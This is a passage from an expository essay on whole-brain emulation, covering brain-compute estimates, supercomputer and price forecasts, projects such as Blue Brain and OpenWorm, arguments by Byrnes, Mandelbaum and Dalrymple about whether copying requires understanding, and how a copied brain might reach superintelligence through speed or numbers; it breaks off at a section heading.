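A third method shows how much the two questions differ. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, 10²², is already higher, because simulating a machine's physics can take far more arithmetic than the machine itself performs. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers takes far more arithmetic than the addition itself.

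Quoting either figure as "the computing power of the brain" would therefore be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) collects published estimates that run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and some of that spread comes from mixing these two questions. Carlsmith's estimate is useful for claim C, where an engineer may use any method. The roadmap's estimate is the relevant one for a brain replica. A team could not use even a perfect version of Carlsmith's number to work out how much computing it needs to preserve someone's memories.

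### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

The fastest computer in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed on the standard test as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is about two thousand times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and about twice the roadmap's figure for running a spiking copy in real time. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists four other machines at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or above and gives LineShine's power use as 42.2 megawatts. At that efficiency, a spiking copy would need about 19 megawatts, roughly a million times what a brain uses.

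More detailed copies are still far off. With enough memory, LineShine would take about 76 minutes to simulate one second of a brain's activity at the level of electrophysiology, and more than seven weeks if metabolism were included.

In 2008 the fastest machine, Roadrunner, ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected the top speed to grow tenfold every 3.7 years. Their trend reaches 10¹⁸ in 2019, but no machine in the ranking passed that speed until Frontier did in 2022. The gap has widened since. The trend implies about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ by 2026, which is about 34 times LineShine's speed, so growth since 2008 has actually been tenfold every 5.4 years. If that slower pace continues, the top machine will reach 10²² in about 2046 and 10²⁵ in about 2062, instead of in 2033 and 2044 as the original trend implies.

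But the ranking may understate the computing power available. Its standard test uses high-precision arithmetic, which a model of noisy neurons may not need. On a test that allows lower precision, the American machine El Capitan reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, nine times its standard score. Entry is also voluntary, and many AI companies don't submit their machines. The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in its history, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, has a nominal speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. By that looser count, the 2008 forecast of top speed looks about right, though such a data centre costs billions of dollars.

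Price forecasts are harder to score, partly because the roadmap contains a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom present all the dates in its table as dates for $1 million of hardware, but the years on the supercomputer trend fit a machine like Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. Their formula gives about 2026, not 2019, as the year when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The same formula predicts 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar for 2020, and the more cautious formula, for ordinary computers, predicts 2.6 × 10⁸. By Carlsmith's figures for that year, the V100, a chip widely used for AI, delivered about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, close to the optimistic forecast, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4 × 10⁸, close to the cautious one. Fugaku is probably the better guide to what a whole machine would have cost, even though its billion-dollar budget included development, because the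 V100's price leaves out the rest of the computer and its rated speed is for low precision.

Sandberg and Bostrom were wrong about memory. They thought processing would be a more serious problem than storage, and expected that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking copy. That is 12.5 cents a gigabyte, but working memory actually cost a few dollars a gigabyte that year. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the speed of connections between chips the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply, but it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, and their example chip has 0.288 terabytes.

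Copying a brain takes more than fast enough hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to account for the other obstacles by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Each had a randomly chosen level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and dates by which scanning and neuroscience would be good enough. The copy arrived when the last requirement was met. If it arrived at all, it had a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040.

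Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of these futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different record of past computer prices, neuroscience was last most often, in 51%. These percentages rest largely on Sandberg's own guesses, as he acknowledges in the paper. Even so, learning how to turn a scan into a working model is among the most likely causes of delay in a plan meant to avoid a theory of the mind. Which obstacle is last would also affect how much warning people get. If it is hardware, copies of the brains of larger and larger animals should appear before human ones, but if it is neuroscience, human copies could follow soon after the first success.

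### Why the variables that matter might be few

The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the 2007 workshop, gives a reason to expect scale separation in brains. The forum post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* quotes his argument at length from his book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that because the brain's main function is to process signals, evolution should have made that processing robust and efficient. A brain whose thoughts changed with every small shift in temperature or blood chemistry would work badly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't. A team could then copy the signal-carrying variables and ignore the rest.

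Hanson points out that this approach has already worked at the edges of the nervous system. An artificial ear sends electrical pulses to the auditory nerve, and many deaf people can follow speech with one. Its designers did not have to reproduce the chemistry of the inner ear, only a usable version of the signals it sends. Hanson adds that most signals in the brain are spikes, which are especially easy to distinguish from other activity in a cell. If people learn how each type of cell handles signals, they can emulate the cells one by one, and the brain's processing is just the sum of theirs.

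The artificial ear is a good reason to doubt that every molecule matters, but it is weaker evidence that spikes and wiring are enough. It delivers a crude signal, which the user's brain spends months learning to interpret. If a copied brain had similar errors throughout, they would also affect the circuits that had to adapt. The ear is also an easier case because engineers knew what it was for and could ask users whether they understood speech. They couldn't test most circuits deep in the brain so directly.

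Even if the brain's signals are isolated from irrelevant chemistry, a great deal of other chemistry could still matter. Sandberg and Bostrom count about ten major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and they think a copy probably has to model all of these interactions. Some signals also travel outside the wiring. Nitric oxide, a gas that neurons release, can spread a tenth of a millimetre or more through the surrounding tissue. About two million synapses lie within that distance at the density Zanichelli and colleagues report for a sample of mouse cortex. Hanson could reply that these chemicals are signals too, with their own dedicated receptors, so a team could measure and model them like any others. That may be right, but the copy would then need many more variables than a connectome contains.

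Besides assuming that a suitable level exists, the plan assumes that the variables at that level leave traces in dead tissue, or that a team can infer them from something that does. It also assumes that neurons of one type follow the same rules, so that measurements from living cells in a laboratory apply to the cells in the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom treated the assumption about traces as a question for experiment, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers still can't reliably infer function from structure. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* adds that a team that doesn't know what a circuit is for may be unable to tell which variable it has left out.

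## Must the brain be understood first? Attempts and arguments, 2005 to 2023

Nobody has tried the 2008 plan on a human brain, but since 2005 several groups have tried to build smaller or cruder copies. Most fell short. These failures are hard to interpret, because a copy can fail if its builders have no theory of what the brain does or if they never measured the brain's parts properly. Even so, people often cite them as proof that copying the brain requires understanding it.

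### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. He planned to build models of brain tissue from measurements of its cells and then use them to learn how brains work, so copying would come before understanding. In a 2009 talk he said his team could simulate a human brain within ten years and would then send a hologram to speak to the audience. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) notes that he did not succeed.

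The European Union launched the much larger Human Brain Project in 2013, with Markram as its director. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project's backers promised €1 billion and it received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour. A network of 18 laboratories left, more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the project's board voted in February 2015 to replace the committee.

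The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications by researchers at 155 institutions. The project also produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and personalised brain models, which combine a patient's scans with equations to help surgeons find where seizures start. Doctors have been testing these models in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. The models are brain simulations, but nobody expects them to have the patient's memories.

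Blue Brain's best-known result is a model of a small piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and reconstructed the shapes of 1,009 of them on a computer. They sorted neurons into 55 types by shape, or 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour, and filled a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres with about 31,000 model neurons. They had no connectome for this tissue, so their software placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the numbers biologists had measured, leaving about 37 million.

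The model reproduced several patterns that other researchers had recorded in living animals. As activity spread through it, some groups of three neurons tended to fire in a fixed order at precise intervals, as they do in the living cortex. It also had "choristers", which fire along with their neighbours, and "soloists", which don't, though it had somewhat more choristers than real tissue. Markram and colleagues did not tune the model to get these results, but the patterns appeared only in a narrow range of calcium levels. The model also showed that a dozen earlier studies had reported too few cells to account for the number of synapses, and new measurements confirmed that the counts were too low.

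These are real successes, but they concern firing patterns rather than behaviour. Markram and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including plasticity, neuromodulation and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). A human brain also has nearly three million times as many neurons as the model.

The Blue Brain Project closed in 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says the team can now build model mouse brains semi-automatically, but that the models capture average information and are not exact twins of any particular brain. At best, such a model could reach Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic grade, not the individual one.

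The two projects are strong evidence against Markram's timetable but weak evidence for claim B, because their builders lacked not only a theory of the brain but also a connectome, rules for plasticity and, for some years, stable management. The projects count more strongly against the hope that building a model of the brain would lead to understanding it. Marder (2015) argues in *Understanding Brains* that a model that slavishly reproduces a brain's structure will be as hard to understand as the brain itself, and will also be wrong, because each added detail brings its own approximations.

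### A worm with 302 neurons

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. If a wiring diagram were enough, somebody should have made a working copy long ago. In the 2010s the volunteer-led project OpenWorm combined the diagram with models of ion channels and a simulated body. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) describes the range of behaviour of such worm models as "limited and often inaccurate", though he considers them remarkable given how little money was spent on them.

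David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, suspected that the obstacle was a lack of data from living worms. His MIT project, Nemaload, was to use optogenetics, which lets an experimenter control neurons with light, to disturb a worm's nervous system thousands of times and record its responses. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that he abandoned Nemaload in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025. It attributes OpenWorm's slow progress to a lack of data.

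The worm's connectome, like any other, leaves out how strong the synapses are, and often whether they excite or inhibit. In 2023 researchers published the kind of measurements Dalrymple had wanted. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 10,438 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses.

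So the worm shows that a connectome alone is not enough. A team that also knew how every neuron and synapse behaves might still succeed, but until 2023 nobody had come close to knowing that. The worm is also harder to study than its size suggests. Its neurons are tiny and hard to record from with electrodes, and most of them send graded signals instead of spikes, so methods developed for larger animals often don't work on it.

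### Thirty neurons in a lobster

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion, which drives the muscles of the stomach. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* gives its size as 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. The ganglion produces a fast rhythm with a period of about one second and a slower chewing rhythm with a period of 5 to 15 seconds. According to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, biologists began studying such small systems in the mid-twentieth century, hoping that a wiring diagram and electrical recordings would together explain how they control behaviour. The paper calls progress slow and the simplicity of these systems "more apparent than real".

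Even working out the wiring was difficult. In the early 1980s Eve Marder and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of neuron in a lobster and realised that nine different circuits would fit the recordings equally well. Some of the neurons share electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell, so a signal can take several routes. One neuron seemed to inhibit another directly but was acting through a third. Marder and Eisen identified the true circuit only by killing selected neurons with light and seeing what changed.

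Knowing the true circuit did not solve the problem either. Marder describes a later computer model with only five neurons, in which three entirely different mechanisms could produce almost the same change in rhythm. A model that reproduces the rhythm may therefore have the wrong mechanism, and the error may not show until conditions change.

Conditions change often, because the ganglion is bathed in neuromodulators. *Dopamine*, a review of how that chemical affects circuits for movement, reports that it alters every aspect of the fast rhythm's circuit, including the currents within each neuron, the strength of the synapses and the place where spikes start. In terms of the simple neuron model used in emulation plans, quantities that looked like constants depend on the mixture of chemicals present, m:

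Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + (Δt/τᵢ(m))(V₀ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(m)sⱼ

As before, τ sets how slowly a neuron's voltage drifts back to rest, and w is a synapse's strength. Measuring τ and w in one mixture of modulators gives their values only for that mixture. Ten modulators, each either present or absent, can form 1,024 mixtures, and the modulators' effects may not simply add up.

These findings show that component understanding is much harder to get than the phrase "how each neuron turns inputs into outputs" suggests. They have less bearing on system understanding. Biologists have known for decades what this ganglion is for, but that knowledge has not made it easy to model.

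### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would work on a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of one, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among all 3,510 transistors, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. They had then written a program that simulates the voltage on every wire.

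The simulated chip can run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours, counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and applied seven standard kinds of analysis.

| Method | What it found | Why it did not explain the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that store a state in time with the clock | There is only one physical type, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring |
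| Removing transistors one at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game. Each does part of a simple job such as addition |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to certain levels of brightness | None of the five examples was directly involved in setting the brightness |
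| Measuring how far transistors switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across large groups, as in brains | Very simple interactions produced the same statistics |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed by region and looked like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some true influences between regions | It missed others, such as an obvious one in *Pitfall* |
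| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it carries out instructions |

An electrical engineering student could give the explanation these methods missed. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits needed to carry it out, for example to add two stored numbers. Then it fetches the next instruction. None of the seven analyses led to this account, although Jonas and Kording could record everything and remove any part without error.

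They also explain why the test was somewhat unfair. They simulated only the start-up of each game, which uses a small part of what the chip can do. A program that only added numbers would have made the removals more informative. They used the methods in simple, classic forms, and a brain differs from a chip in many ways. But most of these differences should make the brain harder to analyse, since it has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness.

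*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering and uses it to question whether researchers can explain behaviour by examining the processor that produces it. That is the usual lesson and it seems right, but for claim B the study points the other way. The enthusiasts' copy of the chip worked because they had a complete wiring diagram and knew how a transistor behaves. Jonas and Kording say their study would have been impossible without the copy. None of the seven analyses contributed to it. In this case, component understanding was enough to copy an information processor, even though the standard methods for getting system understanding from data failed.

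It is also close to the easiest possible case. Every transistor follows the same known rule, and neither experience nor surrounding fluid changes the chip. The people who copied it knew that a game should appear on the screen, so they could tell when something was wrong.

### How to notice what is missing

That last advantage is central to an argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he accepts that a team should start by mapping a human connectome, but argues that the first model of any complicated piece of tissue will almost certainly behave wrongly because it omits something. If the builders know what the circuit is for, they can consider which omitted detail could matter for that purpose, then go back and measure it. Otherwise, they see only that the model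 fails to match the data, with thousands of possible reasons, and may not even be able to tell whether a partial match is good enough.

One of his examples is how mothers release milk. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew about the pulses for decades before they could explain them, because no synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells. A model published in 2008 reproduced the pulses. In it, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to neighbouring cells. Someone copying the tissue from its parts needs this whole mechanism, but Byrnes points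 out that a reverse engineer could have skipped it and written a line of code that makes these cells release a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

His second example is about time. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, but according to Byrnes it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The explanation seems to be two chemical processes that a new taste sets off in the insular cortex. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one lasts until about three hours after it and the other until about eight. A laboratory that tests how neurons respond to the previous few seconds of input would miss this, and its measurements of those neurons might look like nonsense. A copied scientist wouldn't need to learn to avoid bad food, but would need to use ideas from a few hours earlier, and Byrnes suspects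 that similar processes make this easier.

The third example is metabotropic receptors. Receptors are the molecules through which a cell detects chemical signals. Some are channels that open at once and let charged particles into the neuron, and these are easy to model. Metabotropic receptors instead start a chain of reactions inside the cell, which can change almost anything over almost any length of time, including which genes are active and the synapses' learning rules. A team working from the bottom up would have to trace these chains by experiment in every type of neuron that has them.

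Someone who favours copying from parts could reply that, in the milk example, researchers did reproduce the pulses from the properties of the cells. Once release from dendrites is on the list of things to measure, a team can include it everywhere without a theory of how milk is released, and the slow processes could be added in the same way. This is a fair reply to each example, but it doesn't show how anyone would know that the list was complete.

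Byrnes's argument also supports a weaker claim than the strong form of claim B. To notice that a model of the oxytocin cells is wrong, a team has to know that the cells should release oxytocin in pulses, but not how they do it or how the pulses fit into a theory of the brain. So the argument shows that copying requires a good description of what each circuit normally does, which falls somewhere between component and system understanding. For a whole human copy, some of that description is easy to get, since anyone can talk to the copy and tell that it is confused. But the confusion wouldn't reveal which of thousands of circuits was at fault. The Wrights could test model wings separately in a wind tunnel when their gliders produced too little lift. A team with a confused copy would want a similar test for circuits, but for most of the brain nobody knows what result such a test should give.

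### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher of mind Eric Mandelbaum reaches a similar conclusion in *Everything and More* (2022), where he argues against the idea that reproducing a person's connectome would reproduce their psychology. Drugs that act on serotonin change people's moods without rewiring their neurons, and testosterone affects aggression, so psychology depends partly on things below the level of the wiring. He thinks this leaves defenders of emulation with two options. They can say that the working parts of the mind are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller, in which case a copy may need far more detail than anyone could measure. Or they can accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on the biological material itself and a software copy might have none.

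The first option is less damaging than it sounds. Evidence from drugs shows that the concentrations of certain chemicals matter, not that every molecule does. Sandberg and Bostrom had already said that a copy would probably have to include neuromodulators, and their table has a level for it, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Mandelbaum writes as if a finer level would require more knowledge of how the brain works, but in the 2008 plan finer levels require more computing and less understanding. If Mandelbaum is right about the level, copying requires more computing, but that does not support claim B.

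His second option bears on claim A. The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory with experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They seem to see all twelve but can name only three or four. If a signal indicates one row just after the letters vanish, however, they can name most of that row. Block concludes that people experience more than they can use or report, so experience can't consist in being available for use. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the theory but thinks it could be true. He argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might want nothing. It would then have no reason to work on a problem, or even to move from one thought to the next.

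But a person's motivation has physical effects, changing which neurons fire and eventually moving the muscles. If the copy reproduces those effects, it will work whether or not it feels anything. If it sits idle when the original would have worked, it has failed to predict the original's behaviour and is not a faithful copy. Mandelbaum could still be right that such a copy wouldn't *really* want anything, but as with Searle's argument, that wouldn't stop it from working.

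### Measuring the parts anyway

Despite his experience with the worm, Dalrymple proposed a plan in 2023 to copy a human brain before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg and others in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Like Hanson, who thinks evolution has isolated the brain's signals from most of its other chemistry, he believes a team can succeed by measuring components. He argues that people react quickly and individual neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to spread further than the gap at a synapse, so everything else in fast thinking must be electrical. Voltages in tissue exist only across membranes, so the information processing must take place in membranes and synapses, and a team can ignore most of what is inside the cell.

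He thinks a scan has to show more than the shapes and connections of cells. Proteins in the membrane determine how a neuron responds, and he expects at least dozens of importantly different kinds, so the scan also has to show how densely each kind covers each part of each cell. He put the chance of a serious obstacle at about 70% for these proteins and about 30% for glia.

Dalrymple also worked out what the scan might cost. Technicians would soak the brain in a gel that swells it 11 times in every direction, so that light microscopes could see the details:

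- A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres becomes 1,400 × 11³ cubic centimetres, or about 1.9 cubic metres.
- One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
- Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the team needs about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

If researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses, powerful X-ray machines might do the scan for about $3 billion. But testing whether they can would require measuring the proteins in samples from every part of the brain.

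The argument from reaction times works for fast thinking, but Byrnes's examples are slow. A reader of the discussion made the same complaint, that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes of thought and may depend on lasting changes at the synapses. One participant recalled Dalrymple saying that the resulting copy might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery. Being unable to form new memories would be a serious shortfall by the usual definitions of AGI.

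Dalrymple proposes to find out what a scan misses by practising on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue that laboratories grow from cells. A team could record a living organoid, then slice and scan it, and check whether the scan predicts the recording. This is a good answer to part of Byrnes's objection, because the team could repeat the cycle many times without any theory of what the tissue is for. But another participant pointed out that organoids don't do anything. A model could match an hour of an organoid's activity and still lack a process that takes eight hours or appears only in a working brain. Another worry in the discussion was that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted well. An animal with real behaviour would be a better test, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for starting with the worm, this time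 mapping its molecules as well as its connections.

### Copying by training on recordings

A commenter on Byrnes's post describes another proposal, developed by a group at a workshop on brain emulation, that avoids most of the biology. Researchers would fill a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, build a detailed simulation of them, and train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from scans of the mouse's brain. In principle, the second network could then turn a scan of a new brain into a working copy. The commenter says that, strictly speaking, this requires no neuroscience, though knowing something about the brain would help in choosing the network's design. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, someone suggested a related shortcut, which was to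 train a large model to predict brain activity the way chatbots learn to predict text.

Lisa Thiergart, who took part in that discussion, worried that such a system might match the recordings while working differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new situations. Marder's nine circuits are a small example of the danger, since all nine fitted the same recordings from only three types of neuron. Recordings of a person would also capture very little of what the brain holds. Suppose someone speaks 16,000 words a day for fifty years and a computer records every one. At ten bits per word, that makes about 2.9 billion bits, or one bit for every 90,000 synapses if the brain has 260 trillion. Video and brain recordings would add a great deal, and the design that all human brains share would fill many of the gaps. But memories that the person never mentioned would mostly be lost, as with the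 language model trained on a diary.

This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to preserve a person than for someone who wants an AGI. A network that had learned to think like people in general could be highly capable even if its childhood memories were made up. It would then be a brain simulation, and its success would be better evidence about claim C than about claim A.

### The learner and what it has learned

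Byrnes is more hopeful about copying than his criticisms suggest, because he thinks it requires less understanding than most people assume. He divides the brain's workings into learning algorithms and the things they have learned. The same division exists in AI, where programmers understand the code that trains a network, but nobody can read the enormous list of numbers that training produces. Byrnes expects a brain copied with understanding to look similar. Its builders would have to understand the legible parts of the program, with names like "value function", but not the vast tables of numbers, supplied by a scan, that hold one person's memories, beliefs and desires.

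He estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand separate functional components, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. There might be just as many types of neuron and synapse. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals from its dendrites. If low-level parts are that varied, a team wouldn't save much work by studying cells instead of circuits.

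The gene count is only a loose guide, since genes act in combination and a short recipe can produce a complicated result. The plan also has a gap, because the team could not load a person's memories from a scan without knowing how synapses store them, which would take a good deal of component understanding. Still, the basic distinction seems sound. People who say the brain is too complicated to understand often have in mind everything an adult knows and can do, and nobody would need to understand all of that to build something that learns it.

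If Byrnes is right, anyone who understands the brain's learning algorithms well enough to copy a brain could also run them without a scan and let a new mind learn from scratch. He thinks that if copies made this way came first, other brain-like AI would follow within a couple of years at most.

Each way of copying a brain requires a different kind of understanding. Copying from measurements requires thorough component understanding, including of the slow chemistry, and enough knowledge of what circuits normally do to find faults. Byrnes's route requires system understanding of how the brain learns, but not of what a particular person has learned. Training on recordings requires the least of both kinds, but gives the least reason to trust the copy in situations the recordings don't cover. Claim B is true of component understanding when copying from measurements, though Byrnes has shown why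 such understanding may not be enough in practice. None of the attempts up to 2023 could test whether system understanding is necessary, because nobody had measured all the relevant parts of any brain, even a worm's.

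## Could a copied brain become superintelligent? The argument since 2010

A copy that works as well as the person it came from would have human intelligence and no more. Claim A leaves open whether it might also be an ASI, and Chalmers argues that copying alone could not produce one. He calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers who had reached human level that way could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Having children isn't, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying brains is more like having children, because builders can improve a crude copy by removing its errors, but once it works as well as the original, further accuracy only makes it more like the original.

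Getting past human level therefore takes a second step. Chalmers suggests running the copy on faster hardware, running large groups of copies, or modifying the copy to make it more intelligent. He also suggests studying copies to learn how brains work, but that would help people build some other kind of AI.

The first three suggestions roughly match the forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Collective superintelligence* requires the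 group to vastly outperform every existing system across many very general domains, so a large company doesn't count.

### Running the copy faster

In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a copy that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to fall to the carpet. (A one-metre fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.) Eth (2017) reports in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that Hanson expects copies generally to run about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours.

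Bostrom also points out that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons. A copied brain wouldn't gain the same speedup, because a chip needs many operations to update each neuron and has to update many neurons in turn.

Whether speed alone could make a superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Chalmers stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent just by getting faster. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated the same point in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which would still have only a dog's thoughts. *FAQ*, a 1998 document from a futurist mailing list, calls a sped-up human mind a "weak" superintelligence and uses "strong" for one that also thinks better.

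People differ from dogs in a way that might matter. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, noted that a person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper can carry out any computation by following rules. In principle, then, a fast human copy could work through the program of a cleverer mind by hand, but in practice this would take far too long. If the cleverer mind needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for matching human performance, a copy running at a million times normal speed and doing one step per second of its own time would need about 32 years to work out one second of the other mind's thought. It would do better to write the program and run it on a computer, as people already do at normal speed. Bostrom takes a similar view. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually create the others.

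A fast mind also has to wait for everything outside it. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for experiments. At 1,000 times normal speed the thinking takes about three days, but the project still takes just over a year. If thinking makes up a share p of the work and speeds up by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

This never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is ten in this example, however large s becomes. In mathematics p is close to 1, so a fast copy would get nearly the full benefit of its speed. In biology p is lower, because neurons in a laboratory dish take one to three months to mature however fast the biologist thinks. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by living in a tiny or virtual body, but neither body would make cells grow faster.

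The same limit weakens an argument for runaway speed that Chalmers describes. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time, and that the designers are minds running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never reaches four years, however many doublings follow. But if a factory also needs three months to make each new generation, ten doublings take about six and a half years, and later ones can't come faster than one every three months, which prevents the runaway. A thousandfold gain in six and a half years would still be remarkable.

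### Running many copies

It takes decades to raise and train a professional, but once a computer holds a copy of one, another costs only the hardware to run it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy based on this. In Eth's account, this economy begins when renting a copy becomes cheaper than paying a person for the same work. Copies then multiply rapidly until they do almost all the work people used to do. Employers copy the most profitable workers, so Hanson expects most copies to be smarter, more patient, more focused on work and less prone to mistakes than most people today.

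No copy in this economy has to think better than the best human. Employers select from existing minds, train them and perhaps adjust them slightly. The economy as a whole might still be a collective superintelligence if its members worked together well enough.

Readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagree about how much extra minds achieve. One commenter estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. On this view, adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because attention within a field is limited and most papers go unnoticed. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easiest discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene recalls that simple experiments gave way to extremely difficult ones within a few years. The first commenter's figures seem to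 imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the graphene researcher doubts.

If attention is the problem, a better organised group could avoid it, and copies with the same training might find it easier to follow each other's work. But if discoveries themselves get harder, copies would face the same difficulty as everyone else.

*Superintelligence 5* also suggests that one fast mind can usually do whatever a comparable group can by doing the tasks one after another, but a group can't always match a fast mind, since ten people looking up a fact are hardly quicker than one. A group's main advantage is variety, but a thousand copies of one expert would share the same blind spots until their experiences diverged. An employer could avoid this by copying many different people, but each person would need a separate scan.

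### A thousand copies at a thousand times normal speed

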